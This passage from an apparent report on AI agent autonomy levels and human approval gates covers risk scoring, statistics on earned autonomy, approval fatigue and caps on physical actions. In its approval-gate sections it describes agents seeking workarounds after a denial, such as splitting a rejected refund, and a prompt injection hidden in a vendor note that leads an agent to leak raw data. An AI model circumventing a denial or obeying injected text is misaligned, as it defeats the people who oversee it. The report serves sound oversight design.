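### Four actions of one assistant

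The retailer's assistant can read an order record, pay a £40 refund, delete a backup of the order database and send a robot to move a pallet. The table gives each action an illustrative score from 1 to 3 on each of the four inputs, assuming the assistant acts without approval.

For harm, 1 means a minor loss from a single error, and 3 means serious injury or the loss of something the business can't operate without. Scope runs from one person or order (1) to the whole business (3). Duration is the time an error can continue or stay hidden, from minutes (1) through days (2) to months (3). For reversibility, 3 means that nobody can repair the consequences.

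| Action | Harm | Scope | Duration | Reversibility | Total | Sign-off mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order record | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Monitoring alone |
| Pay a £40 refund | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Action within set limits |
| Delete a backup | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Approval of each action |
| Move a pallet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Approval of a plan |

The order record lists the goods, the price and the delivery date, but no address or card number. Opening the wrong record can't be undone, but hardly anyone would mind. Monitoring is enough as long as access controls keep the assistant away from more sensitive records. If the order records included home addresses, the harm score would rise to 2, and the retailer should then limit the assistant to records for the complaint it is handling.

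A single mistaken refund costs £40, some of which the retailer may recover by asking. The danger is repeated mistakes, because any customer can ask for a refund and the accountant checks refunds only once a week. Limiting each payment and the daily total caps the loss. Having a clerk approve every payment would take more time and prevent little further loss.

Deleting a backup has no visible effect at first, but if the main database fails months later, the retailer will have no copy of its orders. A person should therefore approve each deletion after checking that another good copy exists. The retailer could also make "delete" move the backup to a holding area for 30 days, during which somebody could restore it. The assistant might reasonably do this within set limits, but emptying the holding area would still need approval. The delay protects the retailer only if somebody checks the holding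 area during those 30 days.

The pallet example shows most clearly that reversing an action may not reverse its consequences. The robot can carry the pallet back in a minute, but that doesn't help if it crushed somebody's foot on the way, so the move needs approval beforehand. A supervisor can't usefully approve every turn and stop, so she approves the route and the list of pallets. Her approval isn't enough on its own, and the robot also needs equipment that stops it if somebody steps in front.

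The modes in the table come from looking at harm first. If a single error could be grave, a person approves the action beforehand. If it couldn't, the other scores show whether small errors could add up and therefore need a limit. Adding up the scores would have given worse answers. Reading a record and paying a refund both total 7, and moving a pallet totals only 8 because a crushed foot affects one person and happens quickly. Taking the highest score would overrate reading an order record, putting it level with moving a pallet.

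Liu and colleagues had the same problem with averages in their twelve-part score. Their illustrative profile for physical agents averages 1.92, below the 2.08 for agents that only use software tools, even though the physical agents score 3 for action authority, reach of harm and irreversibility. They correct this with a rule that one high score puts an agent in the high tier. But the rule does little to distinguish between agents, since it puts four of their seven example profiles in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier. This matters less for deciding how much governance an agent needs, which is their purpose, than it would for deciding when the agent must ask.

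The example profiles also show how much the result depends on who does the scoring. Liu and colleagues give transaction agents, which make purchases and payments, the lowest score for action authority. By their own definitions, that score is for agents that are read-only or advisory, and agents that can execute transactions in full should get a 3. A 3 would move transaction agents from the medium tier to the high one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and invite suggestions for better definitions. A simple precaution for the retailer would be to have two people score each action separately and discuss any input on which they differ.

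### Earning a higher level

An organisation may want to raise a level after an agent has worked well for some time. Zheng and colleagues mention growing operational confidence and better tools for undoing mistakes as grounds for moving from AAL A2 to AAL A3, but give no figures. LEA, the scheme for robots, has numerical thresholds. The meal-delivery robot in Eide and Holt's care-home example starts with a provisional grant at LEA A2. To earn LEA A3, it must meet four conditions:

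- at least 400 hours of supervised operation in that task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting those attributable to the robot's behaviour
- fallback integrity of at least 98%
- no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse.

If the meal rounds take three hours a day, 400 hours is a little over four months. The limit allows one intervention in that time.

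*Fallback* here means what the robot does when something goes wrong. It must secure anything it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait for help. Eide and Holt give no formula for fallback integrity, but it is presumably the share of such situations in which the robot followed these steps. A robot that gets out of trouble by luck gets a lower score, which is sensible because it may not be lucky next time. With fewer than 50 such situations on record, a single failure would put the robot below 98%.

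Promotion depends on a review of the evidence, while demotion can be automatic. If a grant stops meeting its conditions, its status changes to suspended and it drops one autonomy level without anyone having to decide. Incidents have their own rules:

- S1, a procedural deviation without injury, goes into the log and counts against fallback integrity.
- S2, a minor injury or a near miss, suspends the grant automatically.
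- S3, an injury that needs treatment or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes the grant automatically, and the operator must report it.

In a care home, most of the people near the robot are vulnerable, so even a bruise to a resident would count as S3. Eide and Holt don't say whether a suspended robot keeps working at the lower level or stops until somebody has investigated. Stopping seems right after a near miss, but a robot that has only needed too many interventions could reasonably continue under closer supervision.

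Making a level easier to lose than to gain is reasonable, since wasting staff time on a mistaken demotion is better than risking an injury through a mistaken promotion. But a supervisor who knows that a second intervention will prevent the robot's promotion may wait a moment longer before stepping in. The site's staff must also judge whether an intervention was due to the robot or to something else, such as a wet floor. The site operator probably wants the promotion, so someone without that interest should make the judgement instead.

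Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as informed proposals that nobody has validated empirically. They hope to calibrate the thresholds with data from ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care that runs until 2029.

An organisation can also extend an agent's permission by letting it work in more places at the same level. IMDA describes how GovTech, the agency that develops Singapore's digital government services, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. At first, only GovTech staff could use them, only on low-risk systems, and the assistants couldn't reach outside tools through the usual connection protocol. GovTech is now extending them to developers in other agencies and plans to include contractors later. Under LEA, each new site needs its own grant. Evidence from an institution doesn't support a grant for a private household, where conditions are harder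 to control.

### What 400 hours can show

A record of 400 hours is a small sample, even if the thresholds look strict. Suppose interventions happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The number in *T* hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rT*). If there were no interventions, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives *rT* ≈ 3.0.

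With *T* = 400, *r* is about 0.0075 per hour, or 0.75 per 100 hours. A robot could therefore complete 400 hours without an intervention and still have a true rate three times the LEA threshold. The threshold also permits one intervention. In that case, the calculation uses the chance of seeing at most one, which is e^(−*rT*)(1 + *rT*). Setting this to 5% gives *rT* ≈ 4.74, or about 1.19 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the threshold.

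The same formula gives the chance that robots of different quality pass the intervention test.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Expected in 400 hours | Chance of passing (at most one) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 20% |
| 1.19 | 4.8 | 5% |

A robot that needs twice as many interventions as LEA allows would pass about two times in five, while one exactly at the threshold would fail about one time in four. If a robot with a rate of 0.75 could start a new 400-hour period after each failure, it would have almost an even chance of passing within three attempts. The record should therefore include the number of attempts.

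Showing with 95% confidence that the true intervention rate is no higher than 0.25 per 100 hours takes about 1,200 hours without any intervention, or about 1,900 hours with one. At three hours a day, 1,200 hours takes more than a year. Many good robots would also fail this stricter test. A robot with a true rate of 0.05 per 100 hours, five times better than the threshold, would have only a 55% chance of completing 1,200 hours without an intervention. The fallback threshold is similarly hard to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot follows the procedure at least 98% of the time takes about 149 exceptions in a row without a failure, or one every 2.7 hours over a 400-hour period.

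Three identical robots at one site could collect 1,200 hours in the time that one takes to collect 400, but each LEA grant covers a single robot, and pooling the hours would assume that the three behave alike. The formula also assumes that nothing relevant changes, which may not be true even for one robot. Eide and Holt point out that a system that learns on site may be substantively different after 90 days, which is one reason LEA caps the autonomy of such systems. A new software version or a rearranged corridor also makes old hours less informative. The hours also come from supervised work, during which someone may have stopped a problem early or prevented one by moving a chair out of the way.

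The 400 hours can't establish the rate that the threshold specifies, but they would reveal a robot that needs help every day. A review board could also treat them as a minimum for considering promotion.

### Rare and severe harm

The gap is far wider for serious injuries, which ought to be much rarer than interventions. Suppose a care home would accept one serious injury in 100,000 hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets this limit would take about 300,000 hours without a serious injury, or 34 years for a single robot running day and night. After 400 hours without a serious injury, the record alone couldn't rule out a rate of one every 134 hours.

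A large fleet could collect the hours faster. A hundred robots with the same software would need 3,000 hours each, but they would have to work in similar buildings among similar people, and every major update would weaken the earlier evidence. Near misses are more common than injuries, so operators can learn from them sooner, and LEA rightly suspends a grant after one. However, near misses are evidence only about injuries with the same causes. If a robot often brushes against door frames, for example, its operators can learn about its steering but not about how it will respond when a resident faints in front of it.

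Earned autonomy works well for refunds. If the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds and a clerk finds nothing wrong with any of them, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. If the average refund is £40 and an error wastes the whole payment, the expected loss is then at most 12p per refund. The retailer would lose little money if this estimate were somewhat wrong, so it can let the assistant pay refunds within limits.

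The problem is much worse for backups. If an assistant proposes one deletion a month, it will have made only 12 proposals after a year, and even if all 12 were correct, its error rate could be as high as about 22%. The retailer would probably be using a different model by the time it had enough evidence.

A track record is therefore a good basis for raising a level when errors are frequent enough to count and minor enough to tolerate. For rare and severe harm, an organisation has to rely mainly on measures that work even if the agent is worse than its record suggests. It can limit a robot's speed and force, keep people out of its path, or make deletions reversible. It can also cap the level, however many hours the agent has run without an error.

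### Expiry and review

LEA's demotion rules respond to recorded events, but other reasons for lowering a level don't appear in the figures. For example, the clerk who understood the refund rules may have left, or the retailer may have started selling goods that cost ten times as much. An expiry date forces somebody to review the level even when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Suppose the assistant's permission to pay refunds without approval expires on 31 March unless a named manager renews it. If she doesn't, a clerk must again approve each refund from 1 April. If the permission continued instead, the date would be only a reminder. If the assistant stopped altogether, customers would be left without refunds and the manager would be under pressure to renew at once. Returning to supervised operation keeps the work going, provided the retailer has enough clerks to handle it. The manager should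 therefore stagger the expiry dates so that refunds, route plans and supplier orders don't all need approval in the same week.

A permission that allows more should expire sooner, but this doesn't always happen. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. Shell commands can do much more damage than file edits. A permanent approval for one harmless command may be reasonable, and CodeBuddy prompts the user again if a later command of the same pattern looks suspicious. But unlike an expiry date, that safeguard works only if the software recognises the danger.

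Some events should trigger a review before the scheduled date. IMDA lists new models, changed tools, shifts in the business, worse performance and new regulations. It suggests a lighter process for small changes, such as rewording a prompt, and a full governance review for material ones, including a change in autonomy. The pharmaceutical company MSD scales its reviews similarly. Agents with little freedom go through review quickly, while those with more need an impact assessment or examination by the company's system architects. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and it doesn't intend to enable higher autonomy levels until the software is in place.

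A renewal should rest on evidence from the period since the last one. Before renewing the refund permission, the manager could check how often clerks or customers disputed payments, how close the assistant came to its daily limit, and whether the model or the refund rules had changed. If the model changed in February, she has at most about two months of relevant records, so she could renew for a shorter period or at a lower limit.

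## How human sign-off works and how often it fails

Several of the autonomy levels that reviewers assign depend on a person reading a request before approving it. Whether that person stops bad requests depends on what the software shows them, how many requests they get, and what happens if they don't answer.

### One refund through the gate

An *approval gate* is the software component that holds a proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. Suppose a customer asks for an £80 refund for a broken coffee machine, and the assistant's limit is £50. The refund goes through the gate in five steps.

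1. The assistant calls the payment system with an order number, an amount and a card. The gate intercepts the call, so no money moves yet.
2. The gate shows the order, amount and card from the call itself. It adds the complaint, a photograph of the damage, the customer's earlier refunds and the rule that sent the request to a person.
3. A named clerk with authority over refunds of that size approves or rejects the request. She can open the order record herself and doesn't have to rely on the assistant's summary.
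4. If she approves, the gate releases that one payment, provided it goes out within 15 minutes. If the assistant changes the amount or the card, the gate asks her again.
5. The log records the request, what the clerk saw, her name, her decision, the time and the result.

If nobody answers, the request expires and the refund doesn't go out. At Sheridan–Verplank Level 6, by contrast, silence counts as consent.

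If approval isn't tied to the exact action, a clerk could approve a payment of £80 and the payment system could receive an instruction to pay £800. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the reviewer the action as trusted monitoring software recorded it, not as the agent describes it, and checking again if any detail changes after the review.

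*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives four requirements for overseeing an agent while it runs: a boundary on its authority, a checkpoint that reflects the risk, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. The gate has that power only if other software keeps the assistant from reaching the payment system by another route.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents by design look for another path after a person denies a request. If the clerk rejects the £80 refund, the assistant might pay the customer £40 twice, keeping each payment within the assistant's limit. The retailer can prevent this by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order and by making a rejection cover every refund on that order.

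### What the reviewer needs to see

Even an exact description of an action may not reveal what is wrong with it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history shows that it contains raw rows instead of the totals the user asked for.

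Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces for presenting such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, assigned 20 to each interface, and asked each person to decide on six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
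| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface quoted the user's original restriction, listed the exact action, described its combined effect in one sentence and linked that sentence to the supporting events. In the invoice example, the sentence described the attachment as coming from raw invoice rows and going to the auditor. It didn't state whether this broke the user's rule.

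Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last interface led to 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the one before it, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two interfaces. Half the requests in the study were harmful, which gave reviewers good reason to be suspicious, so a clerk who sees one harmful request a week would probably do worse.

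Many existing approval prompts don't show exactly what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A deletion prompt should show which files will be deleted, how many there are and whether they can be restored.

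More information takes longer to read. A clerk would need about 110 minutes a day to review 200 requests at 33 seconds each, if she never slowed down or took a break. Real requests can take much longer, since she may have to phone a customer or look for a second copy of a backup.

### How often people approve

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code agent writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

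A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests. A test of whether people read the requests must include some that they should reject.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

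These figures warrant caution. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and people may protect real work more carefully. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make an automated check the default instead of manual approval. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

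An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found more resistance. In it, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

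The two rejection rates aren't directly comparable. Yan tested everyday actions described in plain language, while Anthropic tested dangerous commands mixed in with routine ones. Some of Yan's participants may also have wanted the extra actions. For instance, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and that approval hardly counts as a failure of oversight.

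*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant. A developer can therefore review the finished code carefully but still approve, without close review, a command that deletes data or reads a password, which may leave no trace in that code.

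Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven action types. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and they don't show that knowing about incidents causes carelessness. But they give little reason to think that a warning or a training session would fix the problem.

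### When people stop approving individually

Some people switch off the approval prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises above 40% with experience. Experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

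These users have switched sign-off modes, from approving each action to monitoring alone. That may be sensible for someone who watches the agent and works on files that are easy to restore. It is a problem if the organisation authorised the agent on the understanding that a person would approve each command, because the user has then raised the agent's autonomy without anyone reviewing the risk. Of the 290 file-damage reports, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

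According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A product that stops asking about a command because the user has approved it 50 times may be mistaking fatigue for a preference.

The same problem weakens the case for promoting an agent on its record. The clerk found no errors in 1,000 refunds, which put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.3%, but that limit assumes she would have noticed every error. If she notices only 13.6% of errors, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the limit rises to about 2.2%, and the upper limit on the expected loss rises from 12p to 88p per refund. The retailer should measure what share of errors the clerk notices before counting her approvals as evidence about the assistant.

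### Automation bias and the loss of attention

People had trouble supervising reliable machines long before language models. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation even when other information should change the decision. *Complacency* is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and measured how closely that ranking matched people's performance. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). With more automation, people performed better in routine operation (0.51), but they performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34), and they were less aware of what was going on (−0.29).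 The harm was most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action.

An assistant that proposes a specific refund is already past that boundary. The clerk starts from the proposed amount and looks for reasons to reject it, rather than reading the complaint and working out what the customer is owed. In an unusual case, she might do better to decide on an amount before seeing the assistant's.

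The meta-analysis is indirect evidence about approval gates, because its failure results concern people taking over a task by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning consider its selection criteria reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. Their objection is a good reason not to use −0.34 to forecast performance in a warehouse. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss, because recent work with AI agents has found an effect in the same direction.

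In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes it visibly failed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many did investigate, but they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, or they misread evidence of it. A reviewer's confidence and the time she spends on a request are therefore poor measures of whether she examined the right thing.

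### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A person was assigned to supervise the automated driving and intervene if necessary, according to the US accident investigator's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph. Its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its braking system could not handle the situation. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking to make a collision less severe and relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone. According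 to the NTSB, she looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, overseen its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate ways to counter their complacency. The pedestrian's impaired crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. The board concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

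The operator's inattention doesn't excuse the design. Uber made her the last safeguard even though she could go long stretches without needing to act, and it had no effective way to make sure she was still watching. She monitored the car but didn't have to approve its actions, so it kept going when she did nothing. With an approval gate, a supervisor who fails to respond causes a delay, but one who approves without looking can still cause an injury.

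### Fewer requests, read more carefully

Because reviewers have limited attention, asking them to approve every action can be less safe than asking them to approve only a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical reviewers. One gets five requests and reads them all, while the other has already approved hundreds of routine actions when a malicious one arrives.

A calculation with assumed rates shows when asking less often helps. Suppose the retailer's agents make 200 requests a day, of which 1%, or two, are harmful. A clerk who reviews all 200 and catches 60% of the harmful ones misses 0.8 a day on average.

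Now suppose software ranks the requests by risk and sends her only the top 20, which contain 90% of the harmful ones, or 1.8 a day. With more time for each request, she catches 90% of the harmful ones she sees and misses 0.18 a day. Another 0.2 a day never reach her, so the total missed is 0.38 a day, less than half as many as before.

In general, if there are *H* harmful requests a day, and the reviewer sees a share *s* of them and catches a share *c* of those, then *H*(1 − *sc*) are missed each day. The table keeps *H* at 2 and varies the other assumptions.

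| Requests reviewed | Share of harmful requests included (*s*) | Share caught (*c*) | Harmful requests missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Riskiest 20 | 90% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Riskiest 20, clerk no more careful | 90% | 60% | 0.92 |
| Riskiest 20, poor ranking | 60% | 90% | 0.92 |

The retailer ends up worse off if the clerk reads no more carefully than before or the software ranks the requests badly. If she sees 90% of the harmful requests, she has to catch more than two-thirds of those to do better than she would by reviewing everything. She has time to read carefully, since the 110 minutes that 200 quick decisions would take allow five and a half minutes for each of 20 requests.

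It is less certain whether people use the extra time well. In another of Yan's conditions, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the 59.6% among people who reviewed all 18 actions. An 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter much, but the result suggests that a shorter queue doesn't by itself make people more critical. If a clerk catches only 17% of harmful requests even when fresh, as in Anthropic's experiment, ranking would barely help. She would miss 1.69 harmful requests a day if she reviewed only the top 20, compared with 1.73 if she reviewed all 200 at the overall catch rate of 13.6%.

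The retailer can measure *c* by occasionally planting a fake harmful request that the gate will block even if the clerk approves it. Measuring *s* is harder, because checking ten of the 180 unreviewed requests at random each day would turn up a harmful one only about every 90 days on average. The retailer should therefore keep actions that could cause grave harm out of the unreviewed group, however the software ranks them.

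### Where a person's approval adds most

Software can decide many cases without a person's attention. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their interface as an automatic block on two small language-model agents. Each agent went through 120 malicious runs with the monitor and 120 without it. The monitor cut the number of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate runs. When the monitor lacked part of the record of what the agent had done, and blocked every case it couldn't assess, legitimate completion fell to 76.7%. Sending those uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, would save some of the legitimate work and use the person's attention on a question that needs judgement.

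Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with testers. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check flagged the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

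A retailer that replaces its clerk with an automated check has moved from a level where a person approves each action to one where the agent acts within limits that software interprets. The retailer may lose less money, but it should record the change of level.

Standing rules help only if they allow or forbid an action outright. In Yan's third condition, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but participants approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who decided on every action individually. These rates aren't fully comparable, because people with "never" rules didn't see the prompts those rules blocked. Still, a retailer that wants no agent to publish customer data should set "never"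 rather than rely on a clerk to refuse each time.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but many rejections may be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the action's impact, with logging and later checks for low-risk navigation and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. It also favours drafts and trial runs, which give a reviewer something to inspect before the real action.

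Sign-off works best when requests are rare and the reviewer knows or can check something that the agent can't. For a monthly backup deletion, a reviewer can take 15 minutes to test that the remaining copy restores properly. Reviewing 200 small refunds a day is a poor use of a person. Even the attentive clerk in the calculation misses one in ten of the harmful requests she reads. That may be tolerable for refunds, but a warehouse where supervisors approve robot routes needs a safeguard that still works after a supervisor has approved the wrong route.

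## Why physical actions are given a fixed ceiling

Supervisors sometimes approve the wrong route, but two of the schemes still require a person to be involved in certain physical actions, however good the robot's record is. The CSA scheme sets one low cap for everything with a physical impact. LEA's caps depend on how closely a robot's task involves touching people and on how the robot learns.

### The caps in the CSA and LEA schemes

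Version 2.0 of the CSA scheme sorts actions into risk classes and sets a maximum autonomy level for each. Irreversible actions and actions with a physical impact cannot exceed CSA Level 1, where a person approves each action. This maximum is supposed to be a hard constraint, but executives may accept the risk of exceeding it, so it works more like a strict default with an exception procedure.

Read literally, the cap prevents a warehouse supervisor from approving a route and a list of six pallets, because approving a plan is CSA Level 2. The retailer could call the whole trip a single action, but then the cap would restrict very little. It could also ask an executive for an exception, but if every warehouse needs one, executives will probably grant them routinely.

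LEA has two sets of caps.

| Basis of the cap | Class | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact | No contact (C0), or proximity and interaction (C1) | No cap based on contact |
| Human contact | Physical assistance (C2) | LEA A2, with live supervision |
| Human contact | Clinical actions and actions on the body (C3) | LEA A1 |
| Learning | Frozen software (LM0), or tested updates only (LM1) | LEA A4 |
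| Learning | Learns on site (LM2) | LEA A3 |
| Learning | Learns from the whole fleet (LM3) | LEA A2, unless each site controls what its robots take on |

A grant presumably has to satisfy both sets, so a robot that learns on site and helps residents out of their chairs could go no higher than LEA A2. Eide and Holt left out a route to LEA A5 because they think the available evidence can't support operation without any supervision or limits.

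The cap on clinical actions is based on who is responsible for them. Eide and Holt hold that these remain the actions of authorised health workers, with the robot at most an instrument, so a better robot wouldn't weaken the argument for the cap. The argument for the learning caps does depend on the robot's behaviour, which may change after testing.

To justify the contact caps, Eide and Holt cite a 2022 study by Saplacan and Tørresen in support of the claim that physical assistance requires an understanding of the situation that autonomous systems can't reliably provide without live human oversight. But the title they give, *Older people's perceptions of social robots in domestic and care settings*, suggests a study of perceptions. Such research could show that residents don't want an unsupervised machine to lift them, which would be a good reason for a cap. It couldn't show how often such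 a machine would drop somebody, or why the limit should be LEA A2 rather than A1 or A3. Eide and Holt cite the same study for their rule that evidence from an institution doesn't justify deployment in a private home. Both rules seem prudent, but they rest mostly on the designers' judgement.

### Five premises and what they support

The argument for a fixed ceiling on physical actions has five main premises:

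- Nobody can roll back an injury.
- No sandbox contains a deployed robot.
- Bystanders haven't consented to the risk.
- One error can repeat across a fleet.
- Severe failures are too rare to rule out by trial.

The conclusion is that a person should approve physical actions, however well the machine has performed. Each premise is at least partly true, but several also apply to digital actions, and some support a safeguard other than human approval.

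Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of robots and other physical AI, consider direct interaction with the environment the most dangerous property of these systems because its consequences are often irreversible. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, also describes physical actions as typically irreversible. This is true of injuries, but most things a robot does in a day, such as moving pallets, can be undone. Some digital actions, such as leaking a customer list, are irreversible too.

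The underlying concern is therefore irreparable harm, which physical actions cause more often and more quickly than most digital ones. A bank may have a day to freeze a suspicious payment, while a supervisor may have less than a second to stop a robot from crushing someone's foot. The CSA table partly reflects this concern by giving irreversible actions the same maximum autonomy level as physical ones.

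**Sandboxing.** A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that prevents a program from affecting anything outside it. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Thea, software that lets a language model operate a robot by calling tools such as "navigate" or "pick up". They note that coding agents rely on permission rules and a sandbox, but argue that no sandbox can contain a physical action. A simulation can replace part of the world during testing, but not once the robot is at work. They conclude that safety checks have to come before the action.

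A fence is a kind of sandbox, though, because a robot in a fenced cell can ruin whatever is inside with it but can't reach people outside. Alt and colleagues note that most robot applications involving contact currently need fences or similar equipment, and that fences prevent the close collaboration with people that more intelligent robots would make possible. The premise is therefore strongest for robots that leave the cell and weak for a robot arm that stays inside it.

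Wang and colleagues also address the lack of a sandbox without having a person approve every movement. A check before the action can be automated instead. Before the robot's base moves, Thea takes a fresh reading of the distance to nearby obstacles. It shortens the movement if there isn't enough room and blocks navigation if no direction is clear. The language model can't skip or override this check. Wang and colleagues describe the design as an initial attempt and leave force limits and safety around people for later work.

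One argument for a fixed ceiling is that people near a robot may not have consented to the risk. A warehouse worker may have accepted some risk from machinery as part of the job, but a visiting child hasn't, and neither had the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe. Customers haven't agreed to have their records leaked either, so a lack of consent doesn't distinguish physical harm from digital harm. The argument is also much weaker when the only person near a robot is the owner who chose its settings.

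A supervisor's approval also can't replace the consent of the person at risk. A supervisor who approves a robot's route through aisle 4 isn't entitled to accept the risk for someone kneeling there. The lack of consent is a better reason to restrict who can raise the limit. It counts particularly against the exception in the CSA scheme, because the executive who accepts the risk is unlikely to be the person exposed to it.

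**Fleets.** Robots of the same model often receive the same software updates. Suppose an update makes a robot misjudge one movement in 10,000, and each robot makes 200 movements a day. A single robot would make the mistake about once every 50 days, but a fleet of 500 would make it about ten times a day. Alt and colleagues add that stopping a fleet may require people to intervene at many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection to every robot would make remote control easier but create security and privacy risks.

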